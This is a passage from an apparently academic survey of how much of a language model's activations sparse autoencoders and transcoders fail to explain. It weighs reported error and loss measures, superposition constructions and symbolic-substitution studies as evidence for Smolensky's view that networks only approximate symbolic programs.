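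The error also depends on a token's position in the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it continues to rise along the sequence before levelling off. Engels and colleagues therefore discarded the first 200 tokens of every passage. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, so their GPT-4 measurements include only tokens that Engels and colleagues would have discarded. The GPT-4 figures are probably lower than they would be on longer texts.

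An error that grows with context fits Smolensky's view that context changes how a network represents a concept. But the error would also grow if later tokens carried more concepts than the SAE has latents to represent.

### Very large activations

In many transformers, a few tokens, often including the first token of a text, have activations far larger than the rest. Early layers produce these large values, which attract attention from other tokens and can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

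A few such tokens can make the FVU almost meaningless. Suppose that 99 ordinary tokens each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, and that the SAE reconstructs each with a squared error of 0.3. The FVU is 30 percent. Now add one token at a squared distance of 9,900, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly. The total error is still 29.7, but the total variance rises from 99 to 9,999. The FVU therefore falls to 0.3 percent, even though the SAE reconstructs the ordinary tokens no better than before.

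Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten open models. They split the variance into the part along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which activations vary most, and the part in all other directions, which they call content. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(content)

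SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the content FVU is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the content variance unexplained.

Excluding the first token corrects the problem in some models but not in others. In Llama-3.1-8B it lowers PC1's share from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent. Zhuo and colleagues instead dropped every token whose activation was more than 20 times as long as the average, and almost all of these were first tokens.

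The content FVU is the better figure for judging the approximation thesis, because a conceptual description should get little credit for reproducing one direction that hardly depends on the meaning of the text. The large activations still matter, since removing the weights that produce them can severely damage the model's predictions.

### Error sizes from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the FVU for several well-known dictionaries. The Claude figure comes from Shi and colleagues, who report that SAEs of three widths each explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The GPT-4 figure comes from a curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to many SAEs, and the Gemma figure from one that Engels and colleagues fitted. A particular SAE may therefore differ slightly from either of these two figures.

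| Model and place | Dictionary | FVU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, residual stream, middle layer | Up to 34 million latents | At most 35% |
| GPT-4, residual stream, five sixths of the way through | 16 million latents, 32 active | About 30% |
| GPT-4, same place | 16 million latents, 128 active | About 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, layer 20 | 16,000 latents, about 60 active | About 31% |
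| Gemma 2 9B, same place | 1 million latents, about 60 active | About 22% |
| GPT-2, residual stream, middle layer | 3,072 latents, 64 active | 0.4% in total, 14% of content |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, residual stream, middle layer | Four latents per entry of the activation vector, 64 active | 0.04% in total, 33% of content |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MLP outputs, all layers | 32,768 latents per layer, 360 active in total | 27% |

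These figures can't be ranked against each other, because the models, layers, normalisation and texts all differ. Excluding the totals that PC1 dominates, they range from about 14 to 35 percent. This means that a description made of several dozen to a hundred or more labelled directions typically misses between a seventh and a third of the variation in a model's states.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extends SAE coverage to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The SAEs' widths run from 16,000 to 1 million and their target L0s from 10 to 150. Higher L0s and wider dictionaries improved reconstruction but had little effect on how well another model could label the latents. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside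 PC1 is about 2.1 times the total FVU in these SAEs, a much milder distortion than in Qwen-2.5-7B.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with up to 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The dictionaries are no wider than those of 2024, so most of the progress since then has been in coverage.

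### Loss increase, loss recovered and equivalent compute

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) and rises to 2.2 nats when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token then falls from 13.5 to 11.1 percent.

It is hard to say whether 0.2 nats is a lot, so many researchers compare it with the damage from removing the layer's activation altogether. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula for loss recovered, where H₀ is the loss after setting the activation to zero:

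loss recovered = (H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_normal)

If zeroing the activation raises the loss to 10.0, the SAE recovers (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 97.5 percent. Other researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zero. If that raised the loss to only 6.0, the same SAE would recover 95 percent.

Gao and colleagues argue that the zeroing baseline is too easy. A model performs terribly without its residual stream, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. They prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss. When they put their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on the zeroing measure.

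The two figures can describe the same SAE because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose that the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. In the example above, a model that reaches 2.2 instead of 2.0 needs only

(2.0 / 2.2)^(1/0.05) = (0.909)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

of the compute. A reconstruction that recovers 97.5 percent of the loss therefore throws away the benefit of about 85 percent of the training.

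The same assumptions allow a rough check of the GPT-4 figures. Cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the loss by 10^0.05, or 1.12, which adds 0.24 nats to a normal loss of 2.0. If 0.24 nats is 1.8 percent of the increase caused by zeroing, then zeroing raises the loss to about 15.6. A model that guessed uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5. The two published figures are therefore compatible, but the baseline for the 98.2 percent may well be worse than random guessing.

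The SAEs of 2026 score a little higher by the zeroing measure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE for Qwen3-8B with 64,000 latents and an L0 of 87 recovered 98.9 percent of the loss. Cutting its training data from 500 million to 5 million tokens lowered the score to 98.4 percent, so the unrecovered part grew by almost half, from 1.1 to 1.6 percent. In the example with losses of 2.0 and 10.0, a score of 98.9 percent means that the loss rises by 0.09 nats, to that of a model trained with about 42 percent of the compute.

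Equivalent compute also has weaknesses. Better models need more compute for each further improvement, so the same increase in loss, in nats, looks worse in a stronger model. A large model with an SAE in one layer also may not make the same mistakes as a small model with the same average loss, so the measure does not identify which information is missing.

Average loss can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of ½ on two occasions, and with the SAE the probabilities become ¼ and 1. The average loss is ln 2 with or without the SAE, although both predictions changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the model's entire list of probabilities before and after, so it is the better test of whether a conceptual description preserves what the network does. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports both measures for SAEs with 65,536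 latents in layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. On scales where 1 is perfect, the SAEs scored 0.991 to 0.993 for loss and 0.984 to 0.985 for KL divergence.

Touretzky's thermostat rule left out a flicker that made no practical difference. SAE error in GPT-4 seems to matter more, since it loses the benefit of 90 percent of the training compute. The loss may still come from the SAE, because a better dictionary of the same size could lose less.

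### When variance and behaviour disagree

Two SAEs with the same FVU can have very different effects on the loss. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVUs for SAEs on the residual stream, on attention and on MLPs, but the residual stream SAEs consistently increased the loss more. Their explanation is that one attention or MLP block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so a large error in the block's output is a small error in the whole stream.

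They also applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its chat version. The loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model, although the transfer looked worse when measured by FVU. They suggest that chat training added some new features that affect the activations more than the predictions.

Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who built directions from the sensitivity of a model's outputs to its activations. They split the vector for a concept into the part that 16 of these directions could capture and a remainder. The captured part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. In a task about naming members of a category, replacing the captured part with the corresponding part of a second concept's vector brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder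 did so in 5 percent. A description could therefore explain nine tenths of the variance and miss most of what drives this behaviour.

The loss increase also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues compared several collections and found the smallest increase on mathematics exercises and the largest on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Smolensky expected conceptual descriptions to work best on clear, familiar problems, and the result for formulaic exercises fits that expectation. But the SAEs were trained mostly on English text, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this caused the larger increase on the parliamentary proceedings. To test Smolensky's prediction, researchers would need to compare familiar and unfamiliar problems in text that was equally common in the SAE's training data.

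### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

In 2024 Gurnee tested whether SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than their size would suggest. He replaced activations with their reconstructions and, as a control, moved the activations the same distance in random directions. The reconstructions raised the loss more than the random changes did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. If SAEs consistently missed what the network relies on most, the third step of the argument for Smolensky's thesis would be much stronger.

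Two later studies, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024), used a different control. They moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. According to Engels and colleagues, the unusual harm then disappeared.

A likely reason is that random directions are a weak control. Suppose activations have 4,000 entries but vary mainly along 400 directions, and the later layers respond mainly to those directions. A random change puts only about a tenth of its squared length into the 400 directions, so its length within them is √0.1, or about a third, of its full length. The difference between two real activations lies almost entirely within the 400 directions. So does most of an SAE's error, because the SAE has learned to produce vectors that resemble real activations. The error would then look more harmful than a random change of the same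 length simply because more of it lies in directions that affect the later layers.

With the better control, the claim that the error is especially harmful no longer holds, but the error still raises the loss as much as before. The thesis requires only that the error raise the loss. An implementationalist would hope that the error does far less damage than a meaningful change of the same size. Engels and colleagues found some evidence against this. They divided the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it cannot, and found that each part raises the loss in proportion to its size.

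### Training on the model's predictions

Braun and colleagues (2024), as reported by Shi and colleagues, found that the direction with the highest variance at one place in a model had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while one version of the end-to-end SAE, which trains on the model's output, used 2, leaving more latents for directions that affect predictions.

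Training end to end is expensive because every step runs the rest of the model. A cheaper method is to train an SAE in the ordinary way and then adjust it briefly on the output. McDougall and colleagues did this for some of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, following work by Braun and colleagues and by Karvonen (2025). They minimised

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error, and KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The factor α puts the two terms on the same scale, and training treats it as a constant at each step. If MSE is 0.2 and KL is 0.05, α is 4. With β = 1, reducing either MSE or KL by a tenth then lowers the objective by the same amount.

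Delisle and Tan reduced the loss increase without training the SAE on the model's output. They removed the first principal component (PC1) from the activations, trained the SAE on the rest, and added PC1 back to its reconstructions. At the same L0, the new SAEs raised the loss by up to 44 percent less. The way the original SAE handled a single direction therefore caused as much as 44 percent of its loss increase. This part of the increase is not evidence for Smolensky's thesis, because the network and the number of active latents stayed the same.

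Training an SAE on the model's output makes the loss increase less informative about the model's internal states. KL divergence is low for any substitute vector that leads the later layers to the same predictions as the real activation, even if the two vectors differ in important ways. A small loss increase together with a high FVU could therefore mean that the SAE has dropped only irrelevant variation, or that the later layers reach the same answer through a different computation. The squared-error term in the objective limits the second possibility but does not rule it out.

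### Replacing many layers at once

Smolensky's thesis is mainly about processing, which transcoders model more closely than SAEs do. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few atoms, so it replaces the MLP's computation with rules of the form "if this feature is present, add this direction". In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers call a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs a replacement model.

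Errors in a replacement model accumulate because each layer works on the imperfect output of the layers before it. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore add back the part of each MLP output that the replacement model fails to reproduce. They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes include the prompt's tokens, the active features and the predicted token, and its arrows show how strongly one node affects another. Each added part is also a node, called an error node, which affects other nodes but has no label and no arrows leading into it.

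Two scores measure how much of the graph's influence runs through features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's effect on the prediction. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the prediction without passing through any error node. Suppose the prediction gets 80 percent of its incoming influence from one feature and 20 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 75 percent from the prompt and 25 percent from another error node. The completeness score is then between 0.75 and 0.80, and the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

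Anthropic's circuit-tracing report (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of transcoders with 10 million latents each on an 18-layer model. Shi and colleagues report that separate transcoders for each layer had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37, while the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61.

The second score improved much more than the first because the average path shortened from 3.7 steps with separate transcoders to 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If every step kept the same share of the influence, the replacement scores would be about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the measured values. Small errors at each step therefore compound into a large one over a whole computation, and removing steps helps almost as much as making each step more accurate. But the model itself may perform the steps that the cross-layer transcoder skips.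 Lange and colleagues (2026) have argued that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits.

Zhuo and colleagues built a newer cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base. Its 36 layers share a budget of 360 active latents, so the layers that are hardest to reconstruct get more of them. It had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts on which the model predicted the right token. Better reconstruction does not always mean that features account for more of the computation. A JumpReLU version had a higher FVU, 32 percent against 27, but its replacement score of 0.589 was still the second highest of the four versions. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, 452 on average, which give influence more paths through features.

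These scores are the closest existing measurements to hypothesis 8c, but the graphs cover only what the MLPs do. They take as given how attention moves information between tokens, which is a large part of what a transformer computes. Each graph also explains only one prediction on one prompt, whereas a conceptual law in Smolensky's sense would have to hold across many prompts without anyone adding the right error back each time.

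McDougall and colleagues add a skip connection to their transcoders, a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output alongside the features. This lowers the FVU at the same L0, but the matrix is not a sum of labelled atoms, so the improvement does not mean that concepts describe more of the MLP's computation.

### Different numbers under the name dark matter

Shi and colleagues list four published figures for dark matter and warn against comparing them, because they are shares of different quantities. The Gemma row gives the value of the listed curve at a width of 1 million.

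| Model | Published figure | Share of what | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% unexplained | Variance of the activations at one layer | States |
| Gemma 2 9B | About 22% unexplained | Variance of the activations at one layer | States |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | 39% through error nodes | Influence on paths from prompt to prediction | Processing, one prompt at a time |
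| Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 75% without a satisfying explanation | Prompts that the researchers tried | People's understanding of the processing |

The 35 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and the 39 percent for the 18-layer model are similar only by coincidence. A model with a low FVU in every layer could still have most of its influence pass through error nodes if its computations took many steps. The survey doesn't list the increase in loss, which falls between the two kinds of measure because it tests a description of one state by its effect on later processing.

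The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is Lindsey and colleagues' (2025) own estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rate they say is hard to quantify precisely. It could stay low even if every error node disappeared, because a graph of thousands of correctly labelled features may be too complex for anyone to follow. Such a description would be precise and stated in concepts but not tractable, which is consistent with hypothesis 8c, since 8c denies only that a description can be all three at once.

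## Whether a network that runs a symbolic program would also leave an error

An observation supports a thesis only if it would be less likely if the thesis were false. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds on the thesis are multiplied by the probability of the observation if the thesis is true, divided by its probability if the thesis is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE would leave an error with probability 0.99 if the approximation thesis is true of a network, and with probability 0.95 if the network exactly implements a symbolic program. The ratio is about 1.04, so someone who started at 50 percent confidence in the thesis would end at 51 percent.

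The result depends mostly on the 0.95 figure, which researchers can estimate by fitting SAEs and similar tools to systems whose correct description they already know, at least in part.

### Deviations in a digital chip

An implementationalist can point out that digital chips also deviate from their ideal description. Suppose that 0 volts stands for the bit 0 and 1 volt for the bit 1, and that real wires miss these values by amounts spread uniformly between -0.4 and 0.4 volts. If both bits are equally frequent, the ideal values have a variance of 0.25, and the misses add 0.4²/3, or about 0.053. Describing the wires as ideal bits therefore gives an FVU of 0.053/0.303, or about 18 percent, which is within the range reported for SAEs. Yet the program describes the chip's computation exactly, because every voltage is on the correct side of 0.5 volts and the logic gates respond only to which side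 it is on.

Smolensky acknowledged in 1988 that a digital computer is really a dynamical system simulating a symbolic machine. Deviation from ideal symbols is therefore not enough for the kind of approximation he meant.

Voltage deviations in a chip do no harm partly because each gate corrects them. A gate outputs a voltage close to the ideal level for 0 or 1 even when its inputs are off, so the deviations don't build up. Without this correction, a chain of gates that each added 0.1 volts could turn a 0 into a 1 after six steps.

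The design of the chip's gates also guarantees that every step of the program happens exactly if every voltage stays within 0.4 volts of its ideal value. This condition can fail, for example when the chip overheats. But in a case of refinement, the higher-level laws are slightly wrong even when the stated conditions hold.

Smolensky noted that anyone predicting high-level behaviour can ignore all levels below one that is exactly describable. This suggests testing whether a description is exact by substituting it for the lower-level state and checking whether the output changes. Replacing every voltage in a chip with its ideal value would leave the output unchanged, because the exact voltages don't help predict the next bits once an observer knows the current ones. SAE reconstructions fail this test, since substituting them for the model's activations raises its loss.

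But the test works only with the right code. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes the boundary between 0 and 1 is at 0.7 volts. An eighth of the wires carrying a 1 are between 0.6 and 0.7 volts, so the engineer would set them to 0. The program would crash, although the chip implements it exactly. A transformer's loss could likewise increase because the SAE has the wrong symbols.

### Interference and computation in superposition

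In a transformer, the closest equivalent to a voltage that misses its ideal value is interference between features whose directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on this overlap: the squared inner products of d unit vectors in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs of different vectors, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the sum is at least 9,000 over 999,000 pairs, so a typical overlap is at least about 0.095. With overlaps of 0.095, four other features that are active with strength 1 and push a reading up or down at random would shift it by about 0.19. That is usually too little to carry the reading across ½, so rounding at ½ usually recovers the correct 0 or 1.

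A nonlinear step can remove most interference even when two features share a single dimension. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a network stores two on-off features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. It recovers f₁ by replacing negative values of h with zero, and f₂ by doing the same to −h. Both results are correct unless both features are on, in which case h is 0 and both appear to be off. If each feature is on independently for 1 percent of inputs, this method leaves about 1 percent of each feature's variance unexplained. The best linear method leaves 50 percent unexplained, however rare the features are. An analyst who used a linear method would therefore report a large error for features that the network recovers almost perfectly.

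Interference can occur without reconstruction error. For example, a dictionary with the atoms +1 and −1 reproduces h exactly on every input, even though it represents an input with both features as having neither. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that the lower limit on overlap does not imply a lower limit on SAE error.

A network also has to compute new features from overlapping ones. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose construction Shi and colleagues describe, designed a layer that computes "A and B" for every pair of on-off inputs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both A and B gives a reading of "A and B". Other inputs disturb the average, but only slightly when few inputs are on.

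This layer runs an exact program but can still leave reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has one atom for each pair, equal to the activation that the pair produces alone. If A, B and C are all on, a neuron connected to all three has an activation of 3 − 1 = 2. The atoms for AB, AC and BC are the right ones to use, but each contributes 1 to that neuron, so their sum is 3 and the error is −1.

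Hänni and colleagues stacked such layers by following each one with a correction layer that rounds the disturbed values back towards clean ones. According to their proof sketch, the network then follows the intended circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit (2024) designed layers whose outputs are exactly right after rounding if at most two inputs are on. Errors don't accumulate in their design, however many layers are stacked. Networks can therefore store features in superposition and still implement a symbolic program.

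These designs do not show that training produces such networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function separately to 100 features. Under the usual squared-error objective, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, the network shared neurons much as the designed ones do, with each feature spread over 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. Unlike the designed networks, though, it was not exact. Its outputs were on average only about 81 percent of the correct size, and because it had a single layer, no later step could correct them.

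### Replacing a network's encodings with symbolic structures

Smolensky's group has tested how well a symbolic structure can replace what a trained network stores. Their method, from *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), binds each symbol to a role by multiplying every number in the symbol's vector by every number in the role's vector.

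For example, let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). Binding A to "first" gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and binding B to "second" gives (0, 0, 1, −1). Their sum, (1, 1, 1, −1), represents the sequence AB, whereas BA gives (1, −1, 1, 1). Averaging the first two numbers of AB and then the last two gives (1, 0), which is exactly A, the first symbol. Two-number role vectors have room for only two roles at right angles, so a third role would cause interference. Smolensky showed that the parts can be recovered exactly as long as the structure fits the network's capacity, and that accuracy falls gradually beyond that point.

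In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to encode up to six digits as a vector and then reproduce the digits from it. They fitted a sum of digit-role bindings to these vectors and gave the fitted vectors to the network's decoder without retraining it. Substitution accuracy is the share of sequences that the decoder still reproduced correctly.

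In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) applied the test to SCAN, an artificial task with a complete set of rules. For example, the correct output for the command "jump opposite left" is to turn left twice and then jump. They trained a second network to assign each word to one of up to 50 roles, instead of choosing the roles by hand.

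| Task and the network's own accuracy | Roles in the symbolic substitute | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.9% | Position from both ends | Over 99% |
| Digits, 99.9% | Position from the left | 87% |
| Digits, 99.9% | Position from the right | 11% |
| SCAN, 98.5% | Learned, with blends of roles allowed | 94.8% |
| SCAN, 98.5% | Learned, one role per word | 92.4% |
| SCAN, 98.5% | The neighbouring words | 44.0% |
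| SCAN, 98.5% | Position from the left | 6.7% |

On the digit task, the part of the encoding that the best symbolic structure missed almost never changed the answer, as an implementationalist would expect. On SCAN, leaving that part out lowered accuracy by about four percentage points with blended roles and six with one role per word. This drop does not settle whether the network follows SCAN's exact rules. Its encoding may be only approximately symbolic, or the learned roles may be slightly wrong.

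The choice of roles mattered far more than the remaining gap. With the wrong roles, an analyst would have concluded that the SCAN network was hardly symbolic. An SAE has no separate vectors for roles, so it may also make a network that uses them look less symbolic than it is.

The results were weaker for networks trained on ordinary sentences. McCoy and colleagues tested four of them and checked whether a classifier gave the same answer for the original encoding and the symbolic substitute. When the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, its answers for SPINN matched 76 percent of the time if the substitute used roles based on sentence structure and 58 percent if it didn't distinguish between roles. For Skip-thought, the answers matched only 36 to 37 percent of the time, whatever roles the substitute used. These figures fit Smolensky's view of fluent language, but McCoy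 and colleagues note that the networks might use roles that nobody tested.

### Chess and Othello

Board games provide a larger set of known facts. Karvonen et al. (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, 2024) studied SAEs on transformers trained to predict moves from written records of games. The chess model started with no knowledge of the rules and trained on 16 million human games. It predicts a legal move 99.8 percent of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would predict at least one illegal move in about 15 percent of runs of 80 predictions. The rules of chess therefore describe its output very closely, but not exactly.

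Karvonen and colleagues measured coverage, or how well single latents identify facts about the board. They also rebuilt the board in new games from latents that had been right at least 95 percent of the time. According to Shi and colleagues, the best chess SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for rebuilding the board. SAEs trained on a random transformer of the same design scored 0.11 and 0.01. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the correct answers, scored 0.98 on both measures.

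The probes show that nearly all the board facts are present in the activations in a simple form. The SAEs miss many of these facts, so they fail to recover symbolic information that the model has. This is close to what the implementationalist needs, which is a case where the SAE's description is incomplete but a better conceptual description exists.

The probes did less well on concepts of strategy, scoring below 0.95 on 6 of 15, and the SAEs did worst on the same ones. Smolensky listed game playing among the intuitive skills, so he would expect facts about the position to be easier to describe exactly than judgements about strategy. The model may also never have learned some of the strategic concepts, in which case a low score would be weak evidence of how it represents them.

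Some of the information may be missing because the SAE limits how many latents can be active. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionaries for an Othello model needed far more active latents than is usual for language models. In the late MLPs, the number of active latents (L0) was close to 128, the dimension of the activation vector, though the researchers thought their training method could be improved. An Othello board has 64 squares, so if each active latent gave the state of one square, an SAE limited to 32 active latents would leave out half the board, even if every atom were correct.

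### A supervised dictionary for one task in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov et al., 2024) compared SAEs with a dictionary that people had specified in advance. It used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The relevant facts include which names occur and which one occurs twice. The supervised dictionary gives each chosen fact its own directions.

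In GPT-2 Small, this dictionary approximated the activations very well and gave good control over the model's answers. SAEs trained on the task's sentences or on general web text also found interpretable features, but gave less control. The control test, as Shi and colleagues describe it, checks whether a limited number of changes to the latents has the same effect as inserting the activation from a different sentence, such as one with the names swapped.

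Makelov and colleagues found two problems with the SAEs. Sometimes a concept with slightly larger activations hid another concept that also affected the answer. In other cases, a simple yes-or-no feature split into many smaller latents that were harder to interpret. Both problems could occur even if the network were exactly symbolic, since the supervised dictionary described the same activations better.

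The comparison covers only one narrow task, for which researchers had already worked out what information the model needs. Smolensky allowed that concepts can describe isolated aspects of a network's performance, so a good description of one task does not contradict him. But the study shows that part of an SAE's failure can disappear when people supply a better vocabulary, without any change to the network.

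### Synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data allows the most direct estimate of how often an SAE leaves an error when an exact description exists. Researchers choose the feature directions, activate a few of them at random and add them up, so every vector is a short sum of known features.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues report, placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, enough for every feature, and matched the number of active latents to the data. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained only about 67 percent of the variance, and just 3 of the 3,200 directions closely matched a dictionary atom (cosine similarity above 0.8). When a few features were much more common than the rest, the SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, and 7 to 9 percent of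 the directions had a close match.

The unexplained 29 to 33 percent is as large as the error in many language models, although here a perfect description exists and the data contains no noise. One would therefore expect an error of about this size even if the approximation thesis were false. Results also depend on the type of SAE. In the test with equally common features, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03 percent.

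A low error can be equally misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. One kind of encoder, which picks latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error, reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. It used the overlap between the true directions to get a close fit without finding those directions. The dictionaries tested had only 4,096 latents, so none could have contained every feature.

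The scale on which researchers measure activations can determine what an SAE finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the final step in which a network turns activations into scores for its possible outputs. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the second. In one synthetic test, removing this scaling before training the SAE raised the average similarity between the learned directions and the true ones from 0.506 to 0.913, although it didn't change the information in the inputs. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features on the other scale, removing the scaling made recovery worse.

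High scores on a real model also do not show that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but kept some of the directions at or near their random starting values. When a language model had to predict a latent from its label, these SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. In a test of editing single facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Indirect object identification is a stronger test, on which dictionaries with random directions gave much less control than trained ones.

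Synthetic vectors are not part of any computation, so they cannot show whether the error would affect a network's behaviour. The game models do compute, but nobody knows exactly what program they run, if any. A compiled transformer would avoid both problems, because its weights are generated from a written program and its correct symbolic description is therefore known from the start. If the compiler gave each variable its own direction, the SAE's task would be unrealistically easy, so researchers would have to compress the variables into fewer dimensions and check that the program still ran correctly. They could then measure how much an SAE's error changes the output of a network known to run a symbolic program.

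### Observations that would change the odds

The implementationalist's strongest evidence is that SAEs often find the wrong code. A second invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an SAE's error changes the model's behaviour with probability 0.95 if the approximation thesis is true. If the network instead implements a program, suppose that probability is 1 when the SAE has found the wrong code and 0.05 when it has found the right one.

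If there is a 90 percent chance that the code is wrong, a network that runs a symbolic program would leave a harmful error with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. The probability under the thesis is 0.95, so observing a harmful error raises confidence in the thesis only from 50 to 51 percent. If better methods lowered the chance of a wrong code to 10 percent, the probability for a symbolic program would fall to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the same observation would raise confidence from 50 to 87 percent. The control cases suggest that current SAEs are closer to the first situation, so the known increases in loss are weak evidence for the thesis.

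Researchers could also test for error correction directly. In the chip, moving an ideal voltage by 0.1 or 0.3 volts has no effect after the next gate, but moving it by 0.6 volts flips the bit. To test a transformer the same way, they could add a small fraction of the SAE's error to the reconstruction, gradually increase the fraction, and measure the change in later layers. If the network rounds its symbols, later layers should barely change until the fraction reaches a threshold. If the symbols are only approximate, the change should begin at once and grow with the amount of error added.

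Engels and colleagues found that the loss rises in proportion to the size of the error, but this is weaker evidence against rounding than it seems. If different tokens have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average effect rises in a straight line even though each token responds all at once. Researchers would therefore need to follow individual tokens. They would also need to measure activations inside the model, because output probabilities can vary smoothly even when the steps before them do not.

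The way a network fails on inputs unlike its training data would also be useful evidence. Smolensky argued in 1990 that a network which only implemented a symbolic system would be as brittle as that system. An exact implementation should keep following its program on strange inputs, even where the program gives a bad answer, until it reaches some physical limit. A network that refines the program should depart from it by degrees and, like Smolensky's circuit model, more often when the input contains conflicting information. In SCAN, for example, researchers could give the network contradictory commands and compare its outputs with those of the fitted symbolic structure. If the two agreed on ordinary commands but diverged as the conflict increased, that would support Smolensky's view much more than an error averaged over ordinary text would.

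## Separating failures of the method from properties of the network

Nobody knows in advance which code a real language model uses, so researchers have to infer the source of an SAE's error from the error itself. Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict from the activation the SAE was trying to reconstruct. The error should be easy to predict if it consists of features that the dictionary lacks, and harder if it comes from the SAE's own mistakes.

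They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which gave about 247,000 activations per model. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest, and they used 329 published SAEs in all.

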